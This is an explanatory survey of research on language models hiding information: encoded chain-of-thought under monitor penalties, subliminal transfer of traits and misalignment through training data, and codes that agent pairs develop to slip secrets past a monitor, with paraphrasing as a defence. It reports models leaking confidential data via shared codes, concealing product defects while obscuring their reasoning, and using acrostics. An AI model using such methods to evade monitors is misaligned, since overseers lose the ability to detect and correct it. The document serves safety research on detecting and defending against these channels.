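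When a model hides a message on request, this shows that it can follow the request, but not that it would think of hiding anything, or want to, if nobody asked. *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing this. It also places models in situations where hidden reasoning would be useful but nobody tells them to use it, and examines whether they intend to hide their reasoning as well as whether they can.

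Motwani and colleagues described an early case that falls between instructed and spontaneous hiding. They gave GPT-4 confidential information about a company, told it repeatedly not to share it and said that a monitor was watching. A user then asked for investment advice. GPT-4 refused to give advice about the company until it and the user had some knowledge in common that could serve as a code and that the monitor apparently lacked. Then it passed the information on. No one had ordered it to break the rule, so the case is better evidence of inclination than a test that tells the model to hide something. But the researchers had supplied both a person who wanted the secret and the means to send it, and GPT-4 may have been trying to please the user more than to deceive the monitor.

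## Signals that models acquire in training

In most of these tests, researchers told a model to hide something and often gave it the code. Training can produce hidden signals without such instructions or a supplied code. A model can learn to hide information when a monitor penalises it for stating that information openly. It can also leave traces of its traits in text about something else, and another model trained on that text can acquire those traits.

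### When a penalty rewards hiding

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The example of the two trading agents showed how a penalty for visible collusion can make hidden collusion the highest-scoring behaviour, but it did not explain where the agents would get a code.

Models could acquire a hidden signal by accident. Suppose training rewards two agents when the receiver correctly guesses a private yes-or-no fact, and applies a penalty if a monitor detects the sender mentioning it. At first, the sender's wording might differ slightly with the answer by chance, with "start" appearing 52% of the time when the answer is yes and 48% when it is no. If both answers are equally common, a receiver that guesses yes when it sees "start" and no otherwise is right 52% of the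 time, so training slightly favours that strategy. Training then rewards the sender for widening the difference, which makes the receiver's guess more reliable and strengthens the reward for both behaviours. Eventually the agents could have a dependable code that nobody designed and that a monitor looking only for mentions of the fact would never penalise.

Mathew, Matthews and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, showed that rewards can lead language models to hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text. This happened when training changed the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It also happened when the weights stayed fixed and a model was shown its earlier attempts with their scores so that it could improve on them. Neither monitoring nor paraphrasing the text fully prevented the hidden messages. Paraphrasing during training might even favour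 sturdier codes, since only signals that survive the rewrite earn a reward.

The researchers designed the rewards to produce hidden messages. Their result is good evidence that a badly chosen reward can teach models to hide messages, but we can't infer from it how often ordinary training would.

### Substitutes for forbidden words

A penalty can also change how a model writes its reasoning. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers penalised models for using particular words in the chain of thought they needed to solve a task. The models switched to other words and kept solving the task in the same way. When the penalised words were all names of one kind, the models learned to replace names of that kind in general, including names that had never been penalised.

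To check that the substitutes carried the reasoning, the researchers tampered with them, and accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%. But the monitor was a program that only searched for the forbidden words, so almost any replacement would have got past it. Schulz and colleagues point out that the reasoning stayed legible. A monitor that read the text for meaning could probably have followed it.

A harder version of the task used a coin and a series of instructions to flip it or leave it as it was. Only one of three training runs produced encoded reasoning. An account of the same research project, *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, reports that encoded reasoning was hard to produce with Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, because the model either never came across a working code that training could reward or found a way to fool the monitor without encoding anything.

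Larger models have a similar problem. Schulz and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by rewarding it for each hidden value that a program could recover and penalizing it for text the monitor found suspicious. The model learned to pass on given values almost perfectly within about 100 training steps. When it had to disguise its own reasoning, its text no longer aroused any suspicion after 760 steps, but it got only 69% of the values right, compared with 50% for guessing.

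The researchers then let the model invent its own scheme, and a fresh copy tried to decode the text from a description of that scheme. The model again soon learned to pass messages, but it did barely better than guessing when it disguised its reasoning. Pressure from a monitor therefore seems much more likely to teach a model to hide a fact it already has than to hide a long calculation.

Those rewards also gave credit for every intermediate value, whereas ordinary training often rewards only the final answer. On the packing puzzle, the larger Qwen model succeeded when rewarded only for the final answer, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B stayed at chance, so the difficulty may decrease with model size.

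A model may learn to disguise its reasoning even without being penalized for reasoning openly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) repeats an experiment by Haskins and colleagues in which invented documents trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B to conceal product defects from customers. Other documents described a monitor that read the model's chain of thought, and threatened a shutdown if the monitor found any reasoning about concealment. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning, and no reward depended on the chain of thought. The model still began to reason less openly while continuing to deny defects. It denied a defect in 55.6% of the cases where there was one, and the monitor caught only 39.5% of these denials. Further training designed to make reasoning easier to monitor reversed both behaviors.

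### A love of owls, passed on in numbers

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. The process involves no monitor and no reward for hiding. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) demonstrated it in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, using GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. They instructed one copy of the model, the teacher, to love owls and then asked it to write sequences of numbers. A filter removed the 23% to 38% of answers that departed from the required format. The researchers used 10,000 of the remaining answers to fine-tune another copy, the student. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model.) The student never saw the instruction about owls.

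The researchers then asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways. It named the owl 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. They repeated this with other animals and with trees, ten in all, and every student named its teacher's choice more often after training. Numbers from a teacher with no special instruction had no comparable effect, and numbers from teachers instructed to love other animals often made the student less likely to name the owl. The effect was weaker when the researchers looked for the animal in stories or multiple-choice answers.

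Harmful traits spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on computer code with security flaws, which is known to make models behave badly in general. This teacher also wrote numbers, and they removed 34 with unpleasant associations, such as 666. When the student was asked harmless questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, a judging model rated its answers as misaligned almost 10% of the time. The rate was less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

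In another test, the same teacher wrote out its reasoning on school maths problems. The researchers kept only correct solutions in which GPT-4.1 detected no sign of bad intent, and discarded the other 56%. After the student was trained on the remaining solutions, about 8% of its answers were still misaligned, and some endorsed murder. Companies use correct solutions from one model to train another, so this test is closer to real practice than the test with numbers.

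The filters seem unlikely to have missed a subtle reference to owls in the numbers, because the teacher could use only 16 characters, none of them letters. A model that had to identify the hidden trait from the data did no better than chance. The student's preference changed only when the researchers trained it on the examples. Putting them in its prompt instead had no effect, even with the entire dataset.

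### Why imitation can transfer a trait

Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation, which a toy model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, can illustrate. Both weights start at zero. Suppose the model's preference for owls is *a*, and its tendency to write a certain number is *a* + *b*. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises *a* to 1, which also raises its tendency to write that number to 1.

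The student starts with both weights at zero, as the teacher did, and learns only to match the teacher's number tendency. Both weights affect that tendency equally, so gradient descent, the standard training method, raises both to 0.5. The student now writes numbers exactly as the teacher does. It also has half the teacher's preference for owls, because *a* affects both the numbers and that preference.

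The general argument works the same way with billions of weights. Let Δθ_T be the direction in which training moved the teacher's weights and Δθ_S the direction in which imitation moves the student's. If teacher and student start from identical weights, and the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, then for a small teacher step of size ε,

Δθ_S · Δθ_T ≈ 2ε × average of ‖*J*(*x*)Δθ_T‖²

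Here *x* is an input from the student's training data, and *J*(*x*)Δθ_T is the rate at which the model's outputs on *x* change as its weights move in the teacher's direction. A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. To this approximation, it moves towards the teacher unless the teacher's training left the imitated outputs unchanged. A similar result holds for the loss function that language models normally use. So a small enough step of imitation, on almost any data, also improves the student at whatever the teacher was trained to do.

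The argument depends on the shared starting point. In a different toy model, the number tendency might be *b* − *a*. Matching the same teacher would then lower the student's *a* to −0.5, making it dislike owls. When two real models start from different weights, the student's training mostly goes toward reducing the many other differences between them, and the teacher's small change hardly affects its direction.

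Cloud and colleagues also tested the idea on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave it some extra outputs with no assigned meaning, trained the teacher on digits, then trained the student to copy only the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. The student learned to recognise digits well without having seen any, provided it started from the teacher's initial weights. A student with different initial weights showed some of the effect if it first learned to imitate the untrained teacher.

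The theorem guarantees the direction of the student's change but not its size. It also covers only a single small training step on the teacher's exact outputs, whereas the student in the owl experiment took many steps on a filtered sample of text. The theorem can't explain why preferences for some animals spread easily and preferences for others don't spread at all.

### Why it takes thousands of examples

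Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for an explanation in the models' activations, the long lists of numbers a language model uses to represent what it is processing. An instruction to love cats shifts these activations, on average, in a particular direction. The researchers could produce much the same behaviour without the instruction by adding that shift, known as a steering vector.

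When researchers removed the vector from the teacher, the numbers it wrote lost nearly all their effect on the student. When they undid the corresponding shift in a trained student, more than half of its new preference disappeared. On this account, the vector makes a model talk about cats and, as a meaningless side effect, slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that learns to reproduce the numbers learns the vector, and so also acquires the liking for cats. The account also explains some of the failures. For four of the 16 animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), the vector never changed the model's stated preference, and none of those preferences spread to a student.

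The change in the numbers is so slight that no single example reveals much. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small datasets lack the necessary information or are just too noisy. One student received the numbers the teacher had picked, as usual, and another received the teacher's full probabilities for every number it could have picked. A few hundred examples with the probabilities were enough to recover the teacher's vector almost exactly, while tens of thousands with only the picked numbers still left the student well short of it.

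The difference is like that between knowing that a coin lands heads 55% of the time and seeing it tossed. Each number the teacher picks is one toss, and the random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tosses, as it did for the receiver who counted favoured words. Some parts of the vector barely affect the numbers, so the student has to amplify very faint differences to learn them, which also amplifies the random error. Training on the same examples again doesn't help, because the error in them stays the same. New answers to old prompts helped as much as new prompts did.

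In some models, counting how often each number appears is enough to detect much of the signal. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, recorded how often each number came first in a biased teacher's sequences. They then generated new sequences by drawing every number at random according to those frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order. The random sequences kept 40% to 92% of the original effect in the small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo models. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so much of the signal in that model must be in the order of the numbers, which a monitor that only compared number frequencies would miss.

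### How closely related the models must be

In tests by Cloud and colleagues, preferences spread reliably only between copies of the same model, except that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o also influenced each other. According to an OpenAI developer, these two models share their initial weights.

Tang and colleagues found that the dependence is a matter of degree. They used versions of Pythia that differ in their initial weights, the order of their original training data, or both. Each student trained on numbers from a biased teacher, and control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The last column gives the median rise in the probability of naming the teacher's animal, counting only students that beat every control.

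| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the last row is far above chance, and in one such pair the rise was 61 points. Preferences also spread between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. The effect therefore does not require a shared starting point, but it is usually tiny without one. The models were also very small, and the strongest effects between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the student's general language ability had declined.

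Some models were good teachers but poor students, and others were the reverse. A model that doesn't pick up a trait from its own copy may still pass one on to another model, so testing a model only against itself can miss this risk.

The effect also depends on how the student is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it is largely a product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by freezing a model's weights and training a small add-on. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for add-ons of moderate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the examples. One Qwen student, trained under a standard instruction that began "You are ChatGPT", named the wolf as its favourite animal 98% of the time with that instruction in place, but only 1% of the time with Qwen's own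 standard instruction.

Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with small add-ons, but Tang and colleagues found it when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model. The title of Nief and colleagues' paper is therefore too strong. Their results still show that the effect is fragile, and that someone who tests a student model under one instruction could miss a trait that appears under another.

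A student model can also pick up a hidden preference from scores on its own writing. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student wrote lists, and a judge with a hidden preference scored them by how likely the judge would have been to write them. The preference spread to the student through the scores alone. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the difference in scores between judges. They detected no effect when the judge had the same preference but was built on another model.

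Hidden signals pass between models more easily in ordinary language than in numbers. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a bias hidden in ordinary-looking training answers spread between model families, and that none of 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped it, including one that paraphrased every answer. Tang and colleagues note that such text can carry a wider range of meaning than numbers. That may be why the bias spreads across models and survives paraphrasing, as a signal carried by the meaning of the text would.

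*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) studied a dataset with a hidden bias. The dataset consisted of pairs of answers, one marked as better, and the bias came only from which pairs were included, not from any change to their wording. It affected several student models. The researchers could also work backwards from the data to a written instruction that reflected the bias, which they could not do with randomly chosen pairs. A monitor could use a similar method to describe a hidden trait in words before anyone trains on the data.

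### Messages and dispositions

These signals differ in who can read them, whether anyone meant to hide something, and what they can carry:

| Experiment | Who can use the signal | Was hiding intended? | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathew and colleagues | A receiver that has learned the code | The researchers wanted to see whether rewards would produce it | A chosen message |
| Skaf and colleagues | The model that wrote it, and probably an attentive reader | No, the penalty was meant to remove certain words | Steps in the model's reasoning |
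| Cloud and colleagues | A closely related model that trains on the data | No | A disposition |
| Draganov and colleagues | Models from several families that train on the data | Yes, by an imagined attacker | A disposition of the attacker's choice |

A disposition is much less specific than a message, and the one a student acquires may not quite match its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared 30 favourite colours and found that a student can move more strongly towards a colour similar to its teacher's favourite than towards the favourite itself. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) trained students on numbers and then examined how they represented unrelated pictures. In 53 of 56 students, these representations had moved closer to the teacher's trait. The researchers varied the teacher's attitude to two traits, owls and crimson, and the shift was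 about the same whether the teacher loved the trait, hated it or had simply been told to think about it.

Students whose teacher loved crimson named it as their favourite colour 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students whose teacher hated it. So students do pick up the teacher's attitude to some extent, but they seem to pick up the topic more easily.

An attacker could use dispositions to send messages by agreeing with the recipient beforehand on what each one means. Choosing among the ten animals and trees in the study by Cloud and colleagues would send at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Sending them would require 10,000 answers and a training run, and someone would then have to ask the student the right question. Two agents that only exchange messages couldn't use this method, since reading the numbers without training on them had no effect. For the assistant with the health records,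 a single biased choice of words would be far more practical.

More complicated traits can also spread. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on unrelated data from a more skilled teacher. The best steering vector raised it only to 48.8%, so a single direction in the activations can't fully explain how skills spread, even if it largely explains how favourite animals do. The researchers also passed on backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger. In every case the student remained worse than its teacher.

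In one test, the teacher came closer to sending arbitrary information. It had learned to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights, which no student could guess from general knowledge. The student picked up a significant amount of this information only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities, which are not available to a model that receives only ordinary text.

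## Codes that partners develop through repeated exchanges

Two models can also come to share a code without further training, because each keeps a record of their earlier exchanges and can adjust to it. This could explain how two agents that single out the same damaging fact might agree on wordings for it without discussing them in front of the monitor, a question that Schroeder de Witt's argument about strategic confinement leaves open. They could both start with the same code because it is the obvious one, or try out wordings and keep the ones that work.

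### Options that stand out

An obvious code would be a Schelling point, or focal point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. If two agents choose independently and each picks option *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, they match with probability Σ *p*ᵢ². If they pick letters of the alphabet with equal probability, they match one time in 26, or about 4% of the time. If each picks "A" nine times in ten, they match more than 81% of the time.

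Language models have such preferences. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a game in which models earn points for choosing the same letter. When they could choose any letter of the alphabet, groups consistently settled on "A" because nearly every model preferred it from the start.

Partners using a code must agree on more than one choice, since each hidden value needs its own wording. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, tested how closely models' expectations about such a code match. They asked separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, some as senders and some as receivers, to match the values 1 to 4 with four sentences. For sentences about the weather, both senders and receivers ordered them from a clear sky at 1 to a thunderstorm at 4. The researchers then had a program send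 the sentences, using either the code that the models expected or one that conflicted with it. The last two columns show how often a fresh receiver guessed the value correctly before getting any feedback.

| Subject of the sentences | Expected accuracy from separate answers | Accuracy with the expected code | Accuracy with a conflicting code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Times of day | 82% | 97% | 0% |
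| Compass directions | 100% | 59% | 19% |
| Results of an inspection | 65% | 25% | 31% |

The inspection sentences all meant roughly that nothing remained to be done, yet the separate answers agreed far more often than the 25% expected by chance. The agreement disappeared when the game began, so it seems to depend on how the researchers presented the task.

Partners can share a large code without practice if the messages have an obvious order. Two copies of Sol received a list of 64 sentences that differed only in a meaningless string of letters, and had to use them to communicate the numbers 1 to 64. Before any feedback, the receiver identified about 91% of the numbers, or about five bits per message assuming the errors are spread evenly. Alphabetical order probably helped. However, both agents had the full list and were instructed to coordinate.

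Expectations can also make a code harder to learn. When a program shifted the expected code for 64 weather sentences by half the list, the receiver got none right at first and only 3% after 24 rounds. With 16 sentences, it recovered to 69% on average. Twenty-four rounds gave it too little feedback to learn the shifted code one sentence at a time, so it presumably detected the shift in at least some games.

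A choice that stands out to only one agent does not help the two coordinate. In another of these experiments, senders with no memory of earlier rounds often picked the sentence whose number on their list matched the secret value. This code was natural for the sender, but the receiver could not decode it because the software shuffled the list every round and the receiver never saw the numbers.

Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that, for agents with tools, agreeing on the exact details of a steganographic scheme is now a bigger obstacle than building one.

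Sometimes the receiver can work out the code from the message, as GPT-6 Astra did with most of Claude Fable 5.1's pictures in the test by Kezin and colleagues. Dellinger reports that Astra favoured other techniques when it hid messages itself, including Morse code and acrostics, where the first letters of words or lines spell something out. Evidently it didn't need to prefer Fable's methods to recognise them. An attentive monitor can also work out any code that a stranger can. But a sentence that carries one or two bits lacks the long, regular pattern that a reader can test against the alphabet in a picture with 40 stars.

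### Learning from right and wrong guesses

Dineen and colleagues also asked whether two agents could build a code out of wordings with no obvious order, using only the results of the receiver's guesses. In each round, the sender received a value from 0 to 3 (two bits) and instructions to keep it secret. It then chose one of the four inspection sentences. The receiver saw the sentence and guessed the value, and both agents learned whether the guess was right. The receiver did not learn the correct value after a wrong guess, and neither agent was told how the score worked.

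When the receiver guesses correctly, it learns which value the sentence stands for, and the sender has a reason to use that sentence for that value again. A wrong guess rules out only one value for that sentence. There are 24 ways to assign four values to four sentences, so identifying the code takes log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, and each round supplies at most one bit. If the sender keeps the same code, a receiver that always makes the most likely guess reaches an average accuracy of 71% after four rounds and 97% after eight.

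Real pairs were slower, perhaps because the sender was changing its choices too. In one set of 20 games, two copies of Sol identified the value only 54% of the time after eight rounds. In the main experiment, Sol pairs identified it 95% of the time by the end of 24 rounds, against 25% for guessing. Six of the nine model pairings tested, with 15 games each, beat chance.

Accuracy depended on which model received the messages. Sol interpreted messages from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 well above chance, but when the two swapped roles, Sonnet made the same guess on every final check. Accuracy also varied between runs under the same conditions. In three sets of 30 games with Sonnet as sender and Sol as receiver, it was 65%, 53% and 49%.

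Several controls show that the pairs were learning a code from experience:

- **Feedback.** The researchers split the 20 Sol games after the eighth round and continued each one in two versions. Pairs that still learned whether their guesses were right reached 87.5%, while those that didn't reached only 58%.
- **Memory.** In another 20 games, Sol pairs that remembered earlier rounds reached 95%. Clearing the sender's memory every round reduced this to 39%, and clearing the receiver's reduced it to 25%.
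- **Substitution.** In games between Sonnet and Sol, the researchers replaced the final sentence with one the sender had used for a different value. Where this changed the wording, Sol guessed the value that went with the replacement 74% of the time and the true value only 8% of the time.

The messages could carry the secret before the receiver knew how to read them. Dineen and colleagues worked out each pair's eventual code from its final messages, then used it to decode messages from the fourth round. This recovered the secret about ten percentage points more often than the receiver had at the time. So a failed guess doesn't prove that a message was safe, and someone who keeps old messages might be able to read them later.

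This game had no monitor, and the researchers had written the sentences, whereas a sender in ordinary work has to write its own, and somebody may be checking them.

### Messages the agents write themselves

The second main experiment added both conditions. The sender worked for a security company and knew which of four network connections was malicious. The receiver worked for a customer and had to block one of them. Every round, the sender summarised the same short public report, which said that logs were available, a team had the case and the investigation was continuing. Its instructions were to keep secret which connection was malicious and to include only what the report supported. But the sender and receiver scored a point as a team whenever the receiver blocked the right connection.

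The monitor, another copy of Sol, received the report and the proposed summary, with instructions to block anything that revealed or encoded confidential information. Five models each played ten 60-round games as the sender, always with Sol as the receiver. The table's third column gives accuracy when the researchers removed the receiver's memory of the game, and the fourth gives accuracy when they replaced the sender's message with one standard sentence.

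| Sender | Accuracy | Without the receiver's memory | With a standard sentence | Messages delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 26.2% | 27.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 26.9% | 20.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 20.6% | 21.2% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 30.6% | 25.6% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 30.0% | 22.5% | 80% |

With Sol as the sender, the receiver chose correctly in 158 of 160 final checks, and the monitor approved every message. When the researchers replaced Sol's update with one it had written for another connection, the receiver blocked that other connection in all 160 cases, so it was following the sender's wording. With only the last eight rounds in memory instead of all 60, the receiver still got 95.6% right.

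The differences in wording could be tiny. In one game, every update about one connection said the investigation team "remains assigned", and every update about another said the assigned team "continues investigating". Either is a fair summary of the report. The receiver identified the connection in all 16 of that game's final checks when it had its memory, and in six when it didn't.

Some signals changed an update's meaning as well as its wording. Forty-two of Sol's 160 final updates said that someone was reviewing the logs, when the report said only that the logs were available. A stricter monitor could have rejected those updates as unsupported. In four updates from Sol and Terra, the first letters of the opening words spelled the name of the malicious connection, and the monitor let these through as well. Dineen and colleagues therefore excluded all updates with such acrostics or unsupported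 claims. Of the 228 that remained, the receiver interpreted 220 correctly with its memory and 63 without it, so the agents could communicate without either method.

The other senders did much worse. The checks blocked nine in ten of Sonnet's final messages, and since a blocked message counted as a failure, Sonnet's score fell far below chance. Opus established a code in three of its ten games. In one, it used the first letters of adjectives, and the receiver could read 13 of 16 messages even without its memory. Most of Luna's messages arrived but gave the receiver no information.

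Dineen and colleagues suggest that Sol and Terra may have crossed a threshold of ability. But a sender that obeys the instruction to keep a secret will also score at chance, so the accuracy scores alone can't show whether Luna was less able or more obedient. Sonnet had passed on information when it only had to pick a sentence, so it may have failed here because writing one that would pass the checks is harder.

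### When a paraphraser steps in

To test whether a code survives rewriting, the researchers had another copy of Sol paraphrase the final updates from the ten Sol games before delivery. The receiver kept its memory of the original wording, but its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%. If wrong guesses are spread evenly over the other three connections, the information per message fell from about 1.9 bits to about 0.14, so paraphrasing removed nearly all of the established signal.

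The paraphraser was less effective when agents had to work with it from the start. In three new games, it rewrote every update from the first round. All three pairs learned more slowly than matched pairs without rewriting, but they still finished at 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%, compared with 100% for all the matched pairs. The sender saw only its own wording, the receiver's choice and the result, and never the rewritten text, but this was enough for it to favour wordings whose rewrites the receiver could tell apart.

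The paraphraser sometimes changed the facts. In 45 of the 160 rewrites of final updates, it turned logs that were available or awaiting review into logs that someone was reviewing. It made this mistake 74 times in the three games with constant rewriting. If the sender could predict which wordings would trigger the mistake, the mistake would become a signal that the original report didn't justify.

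Dineen and colleagues found ten final messages, out of 48 in those three games, in which both the original and the rewrite kept to the report and stated the same facts. The receiver read nine of the ten correctly with its memory and two without it. This suggests that faithful rewriting can also leave a usable signal, but ten messages from two games are weak evidence, and the receiver may have learned the code from earlier rewrites that did change facts.

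### How much depends on the set-up

The 98.8% comes from 160 checks but only ten games. The 16 checks within a game all test the same code, so they are weak evidence of how often a new pair would develop one. Only three games used constant rewriting. The effect is too large for chance to explain, but the success rate could be quite different elsewhere.

The researchers also told Sol to keep the secret in an earlier version of the experiment, which ran for 60 rounds, but only two of its 20 games met their standard for a working code. That standard required at least 75% accuracy and a large drop in accuracy when they altered the message or the receiver's memory. They developed the successful version from this one, so its result shows that such codes can form but is a poor estimate of how often they would form in a system that nobody had adjusted.

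The reward also encouraged the agents to disclose the secret. They scored only if the right connection was blocked, and the receiver could beat chance only if it obtained the secret. Some real work has this structure, such as two companies' agents handling an attack together. But the cloud agent working with the health-records assistant can finish its job without knowing the diagnosis, so neither agent could tell from the result whether a hint had got through. They would need some other feedback, or a code from elsewhere.

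Summarising the same report 60 times also made the task easier, because almost any difference between two messages could stand for the secret. In normal work the subject changes, and the receiver has to separate the signal from differences caused by the subject. Pairs may still be able to do this. In another early experiment, which varied the report and allowed the sender to signal, all seven Sol pairs developed a working code, and the receiver correctly read 107 of 112 final messages.

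The monitor judged each message alone, without a record of earlier messages, the receiver's choices or the results. The receiver needed only eight rounds of that record to read the code almost perfectly. The monitor was the same model as the receiver, but the experiments didn't test it with the same record. They therefore show that a monitor can miss a code when it reads messages one at a time, but not that the code was undetectable.

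### Conventions in groups

Larger groups of language models can also settle on shared choices through feedback between pairs. Flint Ashery and colleagues ran a game in which software repeatedly picked two agents at random from a group of 24. Each chose one of ten letters, and both gained points if they matched and lost points if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five encounters, including their partners' choices, but didn't know that they belonged to a group. Still, every group settled on a single letter. The four models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, and the result also held for groups of up to 200 agents.

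Testing agents one by one would not reliably reveal which letter they would adopt as a group. With two letters to choose from, models that showed no preference on their first turn developed one after a few encounters. In one example, an agent that had failed to match in two rounds chose M 85% of the time, but with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Such asymmetries add up over many encounters until the group favours one letter. A large enough minority that always used the other letter could also convert the whole group.

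In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubted that the agents had developed anything new. They pointed out that the game's software narrowed an agent's list to the last matching word after each success, which made repetition likely. They also suspected that the models had learned the game from their training data. When they described it to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a success was to repeat the word.

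Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that this knowledge can't explain agreement across a group. Different pairs succeed with different letters at first, so if everyone repeated a success, the group would stay divided. When questioned, the models also assumed they had a single partner. And some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned an established letter for another without any minority pushing them, which a player following the textbook would not do.

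The reply is convincing about groups, but the dispute matters less for hidden codes. If models have learned how to coordinate from published research, that would help them reach a code sooner, and the monitor would face the same problem.

Agreeing on a letter is also much easier than agreeing on a code. The players in the letter game were openly trying to match, and each could see what the other had chosen. Dineen and colleagues' receivers had to connect several wordings to values they never saw. The resulting codes were largely specific to the pair that made them. When Sol read Sonnet's sentences using the memory of a different game, its accuracy fell from 65% to 33%.

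Changing an agent's partner should therefore disrupt an established code, at least for a while. But the agents in the letter game changed partners constantly and still settled on one convention, so regularly reshuffling partners might eventually produce a code that a whole group can read. Neither set of experiments tested this.

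## Rewriting and restricting messages as a defence

A monitor can disrupt a hidden code without knowing what the code is or whether there is one. It can have a paraphraser rewrite every message before delivery, or restrict the form of messages so tightly that the sender has few choices left for hiding a signal.

### How rewriting weakens a signal

Take the sender who uses the favoured wording 55% of the time in each of 400 places, a bias of ε = 0.05. Suppose a paraphraser redraws a share *r* of these choices at random. It doesn't know the code, so in those places it lands on the favoured wording half the time. Over the whole text, the favoured wording now has the probability

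(1 − *r*)(1/2 + ε) + *r*/2 = 1/2 + (1 − *r*)ε

The bias and *z*, the distance from chance, have both shrunk to 1 − *r* times their original values. The sender has to write 1/(1 − *r*)² times as much to restore the original *z*.

| Share of choices redrawn | Favoured wording | *z* with 400 places | Chance of misreading the bit | Places needed for *z* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 2 | 2.3% | 400 |
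| 50% | 52.5% | 1 | 16% | 1,600 |
| 80% | 51% | 0.4 | 34% | 10,000 |
| 90% | 50.5% | 0.2 | 42% | 40,000 |

At one usable place every seven words or so, 40,000 places would take about 275,000 words, to send one bit.

Rewriting also hurts a sender that fully controls every word. Such a sender can normally get 400 bits through 400 places. If the paraphraser redraws 90% of them, the receiver finds the intended wording only 55% of the time. This lowers the limit to about 2.9 bits, the same as for the weakly biased sender before any rewriting.

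The calculation assumes that the new wording doesn't depend on the old, which matters more than how many words change. If a paraphraser always swapped "start" and "begin", it would change every one of these words, but the receiver could recover the signal by swapping them back. Turning both into "begin" would change fewer words but erase the signal. Real paraphrasers fall between these cases, because they keep many of the original words and change others in ways that a sender and receiver can learn.

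### Roger and Greenblatt's test

Most later work on this defence refers back to *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023). The researchers were worried mainly about encoded reasoning and began by training GPT-3.5 to use it. The model had to agree with a user's politics, which it could infer only from a small puzzle about the user's age and a past president. The solution involved one of 18 election years, and the researchers gave each year its own bland opening sentence. Models trained to open with the sentence for the right year agreed with the user 80% of the time, compared with 54% for models that answered directly. A randomly chosen opening didn't help. In two of the six training runs, the model never learned to use the code accurately.

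Training a model to use a sophisticated code would have been expensive, so the researchers wrote programs to hide messages for the main test. If no model could hide messages better than these programs, the amount of information they got past a paraphraser would be an upper limit for models too. Two of the programs adapted watermarks to carry a message. Others prompted GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to work the message into its answer, for example through invented acronyms or the choice of opening sentence, or to devise its own scheme on a scratchpad.

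Roger and Greenblatt deliberately chose a paraphraser, GPT-3.5, that was weaker than the GPT-4 model behind many of the senders. A paraphraser that can read a hidden message can also preserve it, so they wanted one too weak to do so. In one version, the paraphraser received the answer and an instruction to keep the meaning. In the other, it also saw the user's question and kept only what was relevant to the question.

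The researchers ran the test on 256 general requests and 254 maths questions. For each one, a sender hid a string of bits in its answer, the paraphraser rewrote the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. Only perfect recoveries counted. If a string of *n* bits arrives intact in a fraction *f* of cases and completely scrambled in the rest, the channel carries roughly *fn* bits per answer, minus a small correction. A 30-bit string that survives one time in 12 therefore counts as about two bits per answer.

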